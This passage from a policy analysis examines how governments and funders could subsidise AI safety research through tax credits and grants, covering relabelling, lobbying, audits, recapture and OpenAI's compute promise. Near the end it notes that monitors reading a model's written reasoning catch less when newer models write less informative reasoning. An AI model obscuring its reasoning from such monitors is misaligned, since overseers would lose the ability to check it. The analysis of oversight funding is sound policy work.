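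Wanchoo and Humphries make a serious argument that engineers' work resembles research more when AI tools write the code, because more of it consists of testing and choosing between alternatives. They also point out that no official guidance or court ruling covers the question. But a developer could describe almost any failed test of a model this way, whether the aim was safety or speed. The IRS guide states that "Taxpayer labels are not controlling", so examiners must work out from the facts what the engineers were doing.

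### Splitting projects

A developer can also divide the same work into projects differently. The research credit requires at least 80 per cent of a project's research activities, usually measured by cost, to be part of a process of experimentation. If a project passes, its remaining activities can also qualify, provided they meet the basic definition of research and no exclusion applies. A $12 million project with $8 million of experimentation fails because only 67 per cent of it counts. If the company treats $2 million of the other work as a separate project, the remaining $10 million project reaches 80 per cent and can qualify in full.

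When a whole product fails the tests for the research tax credit, the IRS guide directs examiners to apply them to its most significant part, then to smaller parts, until one passes or nothing is left to divide. This "shrink back" rule prevents one ordinary component from disqualifying a large piece of research. But two companies doing identical work can receive different amounts because one divided its product into parts more favorably.

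Grant applicants can also avoid conditions that apply only above a certain grant size. NSF required a real-world experiment only for projects above $800,000, so a team that wanted to avoid one could have asked for slightly less or split its work into two proposals. A funder can prevent most of this by adding up the funding for all of a recipient's related projects before applying a limit.

### Dropping the excluded method

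Some methods need a team of a minimum size. If B needs at least $15 million a year to function, it will end if staff losses reduce the work to $13.3 million, even though the government only meant to stop subsidising it. This risk is greater for universities than for developers because universities have less money of their own to continue the work.

The best evidence of how scientists respond to exclusion rules comes from American research on human embryonic stem cells, which can develop into any type of cell in the body. In August 2001 President George W. Bush allowed federal funding for work on cell lines that already existed but not for creating or studying new ones. Scientists could still use private or state money for new lines, but those who also had federal money had to keep two physically and organisationally separate laboratories. The older lines were a poor substitute for many purposes,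 because mouse cells had contaminated most of them.

Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, measured the policy's effect by counting papers that built on 16 important stem-cell articles published before the decision. For comparison, they counted papers that built on 51 articles about RNA interference, a way of silencing genes. American scientists had pioneered both fields in 1998, but the policy didn't apply to RNA interference. In each field, Furman and colleagues compared American authors with authors in other countries.

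The calculation removes changes that affected everyone. Suppose all citations in both fields doubled except American citations to the stem-cell articles, which rose by only a quarter. American stem-cell work would be at 1.25/2, or 62.5 per cent, of its expected level, a shortfall of 37.5 per cent. The real shortfall was 35 to 40 per cent, mostly between 2001 and 2003. Output then recovered, mainly through scientists at the leading American universities and those who worked with foreign partners.

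The shortfall overstates the loss to science as a whole. A study that moved from Boston to London because of the policy would lower the American count and raise the foreign one, and both changes would widen the gap. The choice of comparison also matters, because the policy was the first to allow federal funding for this research, though scientists had expected a more generous policy from the previous government. The estimate measures how far American work fell short of the growth that the comparison predicted.

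The requirement for separate laboratories discouraged even well-placed scientists. In The Scientist's *Bush and Science at Loggerheads*, Fred Gage of the Salk Institute said he was "limiting my effort in this field" because it took time and resources from other work. *Stem Cell Research's Reversal of Fortune*, also in The Scientist, argues by contrast that the limits increased funding worldwide by mobilising state governments, industry and philanthropists.

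That is partly true, since Furman and colleagues think private money roughly matched public money in the years after the decision. But state money can't explain the start of the recovery, because output began to recover in 2004 and no state paid for research projects until December 2005. Private donors and foreign partners are more likely to explain it, and famous laboratories could find both more easily.

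A funder that excludes a safety method should expect the same pattern, in which groups without other money stop and wealthy institutions continue after a delay. The delay of two or three years is a long time in AI, and the wealthy institutions are often the developers themselves. If the funder excluded the method because of capability spillover, this result is counterproductive, because the research moves from universities to the companies that can profit most from the capability gains and have a reason to keep them secret.

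### Lobbying over the list

Developers can also try to change the rule. If the example developer gets B onto the list, it collects at least $5 million a year, or $50 million over ten years, for research it would have done anyway. A $1 million campaign is therefore worthwhile if it raises the chance of inclusion by more than two percentage points. A university group working on a neglected method has far less to gain and no budget for lobbyists, so the list will tend to move towards what large companies already do. Developers are already interested in the wording of such rules. OpenAI, for example, has requested a more generous credit for rented computers.

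Academic researchers lobby too. Stem-cell scientists publicly promoted their field's promise before the 2001 decision, but the outcome still disappointed them. The limits it set lasted until President Barack Obama lifted them in March 2009.

Lists tend to acquire special cases over time. Under the research credit, payments to universities, small businesses and federal laboratories for energy research count in full, while most other payments for outside research count at 65 per cent. The law contains no record of who asked for this exception, but any AI developer's lawyer could cite it as a precedent.

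A technology can become obsolete before officials settle the definitions that govern its funding. Congress changed the definition of qualified research for the research tax credit in 1986, but the IRS did not issue final regulations reflecting the change until January 2004, in *Credit for Increasing Research Activities* (2004). By then, officials had dropped a requirement that research go beyond the common knowledge of skilled professionals in the field. A similar delay in defining "alignment" would last longer than the ten-year credit that Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed.

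### Alternatives to outright exclusion

A funder with doubts about B can reduce its support instead of excluding B, by offering a lower rate, counting only part of the cost, capping the eligible spending, or moving B to a separate programme for experimental methods. The table applies each option to the same developer, assuming staff aren't scarce.

| Rule for method B | Total work on B | Public cost | New work on B | Reward for relabelling $1 |
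|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full 25% credit | $26.7m | $6.7m | $6.7m | none |
| Exclusion | $20.0m | none | none | 25 cents |
| Reduced rate of 10% | $22.2m | $2.2m | $2.2m | 15 cents |
| Apportionment, with 40% of costs eligible | $22.2m | $2.2m | $2.2m | 25 cents on the other 60% |
| Full rate on the first $5m only | $20.0m | $1.25m | none | 25 cents above the cap |
| Separate track with $2.2m in grants to universities | up to $22.2m | $2.2m | up to $2.2m | 25 cents |

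A reduced rate makes relabelling and lobbying less rewarding because less money depends on how a project is classified. It suits methods with some commercial benefit, where the company should pay most of the cost but might not pay all of it. It is a poor response to the risk of false assurance, because lowering the rate to 10 per cent does not make an ineffective safeguard work.

Cost apportionment works when a project has parts that an accountant can separate, such as a safety test and the product feature it accompanies. The outcome depends heavily on who has to keep the records. Suppose a company claiming the research credit has a $10 million project with $6 million of otherwise qualifying costs and a $4 million grant. The default rule subtracts the whole grant from the qualifying costs, which leaves $2 million. If the company can document its total costs, it may spread the grant over the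 whole project but must still subtract at least 65 per cent of it, which leaves up to $3.4 million. The default rule therefore gives the company a reason to keep good records and protects the public if it doesn't.

Apportioning costs fails for most capability spillover because the same experiment produces both the safety and the capability gains. If a training method makes a model safer and also cheaper to train, none of the cost can be assigned to safety alone. A lower rate for the whole project or a limit on the measured capability gain would account for this better.

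A spending cap limits the public's losses but gives a company already above it no incentive to do more research. The example developer was spending $20 million on B, so a credit on the first $5 million pays it $1.25 million without lowering the cost of additional research. A start-up that was spending $2 million would increase its research to $2.7 million. Caps therefore suit schemes for small companies, as long as large ones can't claim several times through subsidiaries.

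A separate experimental track is the best way to handle methods with weak evidence. It applies another of Holmström and Milgrom's ideas, that different people should do the easily measured tasks and the hard-to-measure ones, so that rewards for the first don't draw effort away from the second. Developers could claim a credit for methods with established tests, while universities competed for grants to study the others. The funder would choose the experimental projects itself, so a company couldn't join the track by relabeling its spending. The track needs a date on which each method either moves to the main list or loses support. Otherwise methods could stay on it indefinitely, as many treatments did under Medicare's conditional coverage.

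Outright exclusion is still the best rule for work that would be dangerous at any level of funding. Funding the building of automated attack tools at a reduced rate would make no sense. The rule should describe the activity instead of the field, so that it excludes a program that breaks into computers but not one that detects break-ins.

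## Checking claims, recovering money and ending support

Even with well-written eligibility rules, a funder has to find out what recipients did with the money. It can check a project's inputs (money, staff and computing), its outputs (such as papers, tools and test results) or its effects (how much less harm people suffer). The public wants effects, but they are the hardest to verify.

| Level | What a funder can verify | What remains unknown |
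|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Wages, invoices and chip-hours (one chip working for one hour) went to the named project | Whether the work was additional, and whether it achieved anything |
| Outputs | A paper or tool exists, and outsiders get the same results with it | Whether developers use it, and whether they then take more risks |
| Effects | The method beats the ordinary alternative in a blind test or among real users | Whether it would prevent a rare catastrophe |

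An accountant can check inputs such as wages in a few days. A second team may need weeks to check outputs by repeating an experiment, and measuring effects by comparing users can take a year. Checking inputs and outputs is enough for a small research grant, but a tax credit for a filter already in use should depend on the filter's effects.

### OpenAI's promise of computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team to work on controlling AI systems more intelligent than people. It promised the effort 20 per cent of "the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Ten months later it disbanded the team, which then had about 25 members. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported for Fortune that the team had never received anything close to that share. His half-dozen anonymous sources said that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly refused the team's requests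 for more chips. OpenAI did not respond to his questions. The New Yorker later reported a share of 1 to 2 per cent, which, according to Tech Brew, was on the company's oldest hardware.

One of Kahn's sources said nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20 per cent. It could have meant 20 per cent in each of the four years, 5 per cent a year, or just 1 or 2 per cent a year for three years and most of the computing in the fourth. On the last reading, the share the New Yorker reported would have been consistent with the promise until 2026, so even an auditor with full access might have been unable to prove a breach.

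OpenAI also based the promise on a fixed amount, the computing it had secured by July 2023. If a company's computing doubles every year, 20 per cent of what it has now will be only 2.5 per cent of what it has in three years.

A funder should therefore give almost no weight to an unaudited promise of inputs when it estimates how much safety work will happen. The promise gave staff and journalists a figure to check the company against, but the team no longer existed by the time they could use it. A better promise would give a named team at least 20 per cent of the hours on the company's newest chips in every quarter. The software that assigns jobs to chips already records those hours, so an auditor could check them. The auditor would also have to inspect a sample of the jobs, since a company could run ordinary chatbot training under the team's name.

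### Britain's research tax relief

The UK's tax relief for research shows that a government that pays first and checks later can badly underestimate error and fraud. Companies receive between £15 and £27 for every £100 they spend on qualifying research, according to *Research and development tax relief advance clearances* by HMRC, the British tax authority. HMRC had estimated that error and fraud in these reliefs cost £336 million in 2020–21. After examining a random sample of small companies' claims in detail, it raised the estimate to £1.13 billion, according to the Chartered Institute of Taxation's *Action on R&D error and fraud vital* (2023). Its earlier methods had missed about 70 per cent of the error and fraud.

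The figures for the following year were slightly worse. HMRC's *Approach to Research and Development tax reliefs 2023 to 2024* (2024) puts error and fraud at £1.3 billion of £7.6 billion, or 17.6 per cent. About half of small companies' claims were at least partly wrong, and 30 per cent involved no qualifying research. Fewer than one case in ten showed signs of fraud, so most of the loss came from mistakes and carelessness.

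Some of those mistakes began with advisers who earn a share of the relief. In one HMRC example, an adviser persuades a restaurant to claim for developing recipes. The restaurant receives £4,000 and pays the adviser £1,600. A year later it has to repay the £4,000 with interest, leaving it at least £1,600 worse off than if it had never claimed.

HMRC made several changes at about the same time. From August 2023, companies had to describe their research on a form and name an officer responsible for the claim. About half had not described their research before. Later changes stopped most advisers from receiving their clients' payments. HMRC also increased its compliance staff for these reliefs from about 100 to more than 500, and in one year it raised the share of claims it checked from 10 to 17 per cent.

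Error and fraud then fell. The National Audit Office, which audits British government departments, reports a revised estimate of 9.9 per cent for 2022–23. Azets' *HMRC Annual Report 2025-26*, a summary by an accountancy firm, gives 6.4 per cent for 2023–24 and about 5.3 per cent for each of the next two years. The National Audit Office still judged the losses large enough to qualify its opinion on HMRC's 2025–26 accounts. The reforms overlapped, so these figures don't separate the effect of the form from that of the extra inspectors.

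HMRC's checks also burdened honest companies. The average check in 2023–24 took 246 days, and nearly a quarter of checks ended without any correction. Complaints doubled to 423, and HMRC upheld 207 of the 475 it decided that year. Some claims failed because of a typing error in a tax reference or a date on the new form. HMRC has accepted corrections of such errors only since July 2025, according to its *Research and Development (R&D) Communication Forum Minutes*.

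Claims from small and medium-sized companies also fell by 23 per cent in one year, and the value of claims fell most among companies that had spent less than £20,000. HMRC says many of the lost claims came from sectors such as hospitality, where it expects little research. But in its random sample, about half of the claims of that size were entirely correct. Unless the reforms discouraged only the bad claims, some companies doing real research stopped claiming money they were due.

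TaxWatch's *The SME R&D tax relief scheme* concludes that governments should prevent such problems when they first design a relief. For an AI safety credit, that would mean checking a random sample of claims from the first year, requiring a description with every claim, and letting companies correct small errors. HMRC is also testing an optional service that settles key points before a company claims. A service like this would suit a credit with only a few large claimants, because officials could answer them all.

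### What an AI safety claim would add

The worst British claims were easy to recognise once somebody looked, because even a non-specialist can doubt that a restaurant does research. AI developers clearly do research, so an inspector would have to decide whether a particular experiment was safety work. Few people can make that judgement, and many of them have worked for a claimant or hope to. A tax authority could borrow specialists from a body such as AISI and bar them from joining any company whose claims they had reviewed in the previous year or two.

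Secrecy makes inspection harder. The best evidence about a filter includes the attacks that defeat it, which nobody should publish, and a developer won't send an unreleased model to a tax office. Inspectors could work on the developer's premises and publish only their conclusions. The developer would have to keep the underlying records so that a second inspector could check the first one's work.

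Computing costs are the easiest part of a claim to inflate, because safety and capability teams share the same machines. Suppose a cluster costs £200 million a year and stands idle 40 per cent of the time. The safety team uses 6 per cent of its capacity, which is 10 per cent of the hours in use. The safety cost is £12 million if the company charges the team for its share of capacity, and £20 million if it charges for its share of the hours in use. A 25 per cent credit would therefore pay either £3 million or £5 million for the same work. A government has to choose one method in advance and apply it to every claimant.

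New state laws could provide some of the inspection. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes a July 2026 act that requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. California and New York already imposed safety and reporting duties, but Illinois was the first state to require such audits. The requirement applies to companies that earned more than $500 million in the previous year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that auditors must get all the material they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of what the company publishes. The company may add its own rules on security and confidentiality.

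Another law firm, Cooley (2026), sees a wider shift from asking companies to describe their risk management to making them show that it works. The auditor's access is the most useful part for a funder. Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed a tax credit that would require a public risk framework, and the Illinois auditor will already be checking whether the company follows one.

But the audits cover much less than a funder needs. They check compliance with the act's framework requirements, so an auditor could approve a company whose safety methods don't work or whose research budget has shrunk. They leave out universities and most start-ups. The auditor has the same conflict of interest as any evaluator paid by a developer. The audit requirement doesn't begin until January 2028.

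The outside audits in the White House accord are voluntary, so a funder that wants to rely on them should require them in its contract. With either kind of audit, the funder could pay the auditor a little more to report on safety spending and computing during the same visit.

### Taking money back

When an inspection finds a breach, the government may want to take the subsidy back, which is called recapture. A false statement about spending is the easiest trigger to apply. A broken condition, such as a failure to publish results, also works if the contract says what the recipient must publish and when. Eyal-Cohen and Arbel's proposal to take tax benefits back from unsafe developers needs a more exact trigger than "unsafe", because companies will dispute what that means. The trigger could be releasing a model without running the tests that the company's own framework requires.

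Funders should never take back a grant because the method failed. Research can fail even when everyone has done what they promised, and the threat of having to return the money would discourage the uncertain work that grants are meant to support.

The time limit for checking claims has to protect honest recipients without rewarding concealment. HMRC generally has 12 months from the date of a claim to open a check. It can act later if it discovers an error that an officer couldn't reasonably have spotted from the information available, and how much later depends on the company's behaviour. An AI safety credit could use the same rule. A company that made an honest mistake would then know after a year that it could keep the money, but one that hid a failed test would remain liable for much longer.

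Whether a funder can prove a breach depends on how the condition is worded. In 2023–24 HMRC settled 89 per cent of its checks by agreement, and its independent reviewers upheld 214 of the 251 decisions they finished reviewing. Those disputes concerned legally defined terms and costs that companies record, whereas no record could have settled what OpenAI's 20 per cent meant. Funders should therefore specify in each condition which record would prove a breach, and require the recipient to keep it until the time limit expires.

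Recapture also gives companies a reason to hide problems. Suppose a developer has received £10 million and finds that it broke a condition. If it reports the breach, it repays the £10 million. If it stays silent, it has a 17 per cent chance of being caught, the same as the share of claims HMRC checked in 2023–24. Staying silent then costs less on average unless being caught brings a penalty of about £49 million on top of the repayment. If developers that report a breach repay only £3 million, a penalty of about £8 million is enough to make reporting cheaper. The government recovers less from each developer that reports a breach, but it learns about more breaches.

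Funders should treat a technical failure more gently still. Hospitals may be relying on a filter that its maker has just found to be useless, and they need to know quickly. The maker should keep the money it has already received and perhaps get six more months of payments while it looks for a fix. If reporting the failure ended all support immediately, many companies would report it late.

Some recipients can't repay the money. A start-up may be bankrupt, and a university will have spent the grant on wages. HMRC tries to start checks before it pays. AISI goes further by paying grants in arrears, which leaves less to recover when a team breaks the grant's terms.

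### Milestones, sunsets and the Safeguarded AI programme

Funders usually end support because it no longer makes sense, not because someone broke a rule. Suppose a £15 million programme has a 70 per cent chance of failing, and half of the failures are visible after the first £5 million has been spent. A funder that pays in three equal stages and stops when it sees a failure saves £10 million in 35 per cent of cases, or £3.5 million on average. It saves nothing if its milestones, such as "train the detector by March", show only that the team has been working. A pass mark like the one suggested for finding planted faults gives the funder a reason to stop or continue.

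A sunset date is when support ends unless the funder renews it. It deals with programmes that nobody has a reason to question, whereas milestones are for projects that go wrong.

ARIA's £59 million Safeguarded AI programme is a rare public example of a funder stopping part of its own plan. The programme originally aimed to show that powerful AI could do useful work within mathematically proven limits, and to build agreement that such systems should operate only behind a "gatekeeper" that enforces those limits. As part of the plan, ARIA would award £18 million to a single non-profit organisation to develop the necessary machine learning. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the agency first paid up to five teams to spend three and a half months writing full proposals.

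In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the award shortly before applications closed. In the agency's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, says the last four or five leading models had been more capable than he expected. He now thought many of the abilities he had planned to pay for would soon arrive "by default". He told colleagues he would probably choose none of the applicants, and the agency's chief technology officer replied, "What if we just stop it right now?" The chief executive agreed during a call.

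In the terms used for tax credits, the award had lost its additionality. ARIA could act on this at little cost because it had funded the work in stages. It had paid for short planning projects and still had the £18 million. *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan that Ammann published as the new director in May 2026, says the money went to tools for mathematical proof instead. It also gives a second reason for the change, that an early international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely.

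ARIA later dropped a second call, for uses in physical systems such as energy networks. ARIA had assumed that companies might keep high-risk AI from the public, and it now describes progress as "falsifying" that hypothesis. Existing projects in that area continue to their planned end, and a few teams with exceptional progress may get extensions. This treats researchers fairly. A team will avoid hiring anybody for more than a few months if it expects to lose its funding whenever the funder's plans change.

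The process also had weaknesses. Dalrymple says it hadn't occurred to him that ARIA could withdraw from the selection process so late, which suggests that no rule agreed in advance prompted the decision. The planning teams had already worked for a few months when a conversation led ARIA to withdraw. A funder could avoid this by listing at the start which outside developments would make an award unnecessary, and checking for them just before each stage.

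A funder can also change direction without finding out whether the original method works. ARIA stopped because of what other developers were achieving and because the politics had changed. Neither reason shows whether a gatekeeper would work, so another funder would be wrong to treat the cancellation as evidence against the method.

The new plan puts £22 million into eight cybersecurity projects, an average of £2.75 million each. The teams work in eight-week cycles, and a separate group attacks each system they have proved secure. These attacks could reveal within months that a proof rests on a false assumption. The programme ends in late 2027, and Ammann leaves open whether to hold another call that year. The mathematicians who want to verify a power grid's controller are less likely to duplicate ARIA's work, because the agency has moved away from their subject for now.

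### A failed project or a failed method

When a project fails, the funder has to decide how much the failure should lower its confidence in the method. Suppose a method has a 30 per cent chance of being sound, a competent team gets a sound method to work 60 per cent of the time, and no team can get an unsound one to work. The chance that the method is sound falls to about 15 per cent after one failure and about 6 per cent after a second team fails independently. Six per cent is far too low for the £15 million programme in the earlier example, which needed 30 per cent, but it could still justify another £200,000 grant.

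The calculation assumes that each team gave the method a fair trial. If the chips arrived six months late or the only engineer left, the failure is almost no evidence about the method. If two teams failed using the same faulty software, their results should count as closer to one failure than two. A funder should ask every team to state in its final report whether the planned test took place and what would have to change for a second attempt. It should publish those reports so that other funders don't pay to repeat the same mistake.

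### Benefits that expire

A method can also work when the funder tests it and stop working later. Monitors that read a model's written reasoning are especially vulnerable to this. If a developer's newest model writes less informative reasoning than its predecessor, the same monitor will catch less.

Suppose a monitor prevents £5 million of harm in its first year, and each year's new models halve that figure. A tax credit for using it costs the public £2 million a year.

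| Year | Harm prevented | Cost of the credit | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £5.0m | £2m | £3.0m |
| 2 | £2.5m | £2m | £0.5m |
| 3 | £1.25m | £2m | −£0.75m |
| 4 | £0.6m | £2m | −£1.4m |

Stopping after the second year leaves a total gain of £3.5 million. A ten-year credit would cost £20 million and prevent about £10 million of harm. The ten-year limit in the American proposal is reasonable for reviewing a whole scheme, but far too long for any one method that depends on how current models behave.

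Each method should therefore have its own expiry date, which depends on new model releases as well as the calendar. A credit for a monitor could lapse six months after a developer releases a major new model, unless an independent team has repeated the test on that model and the monitor has passed. The funder should pay for the repeat test, because a developer that pays for it can also choose who runs it. Proofs about ordinary software remain valid when AI models change, but someone has to check them again whenever engineers change the software or the equipment it controls.
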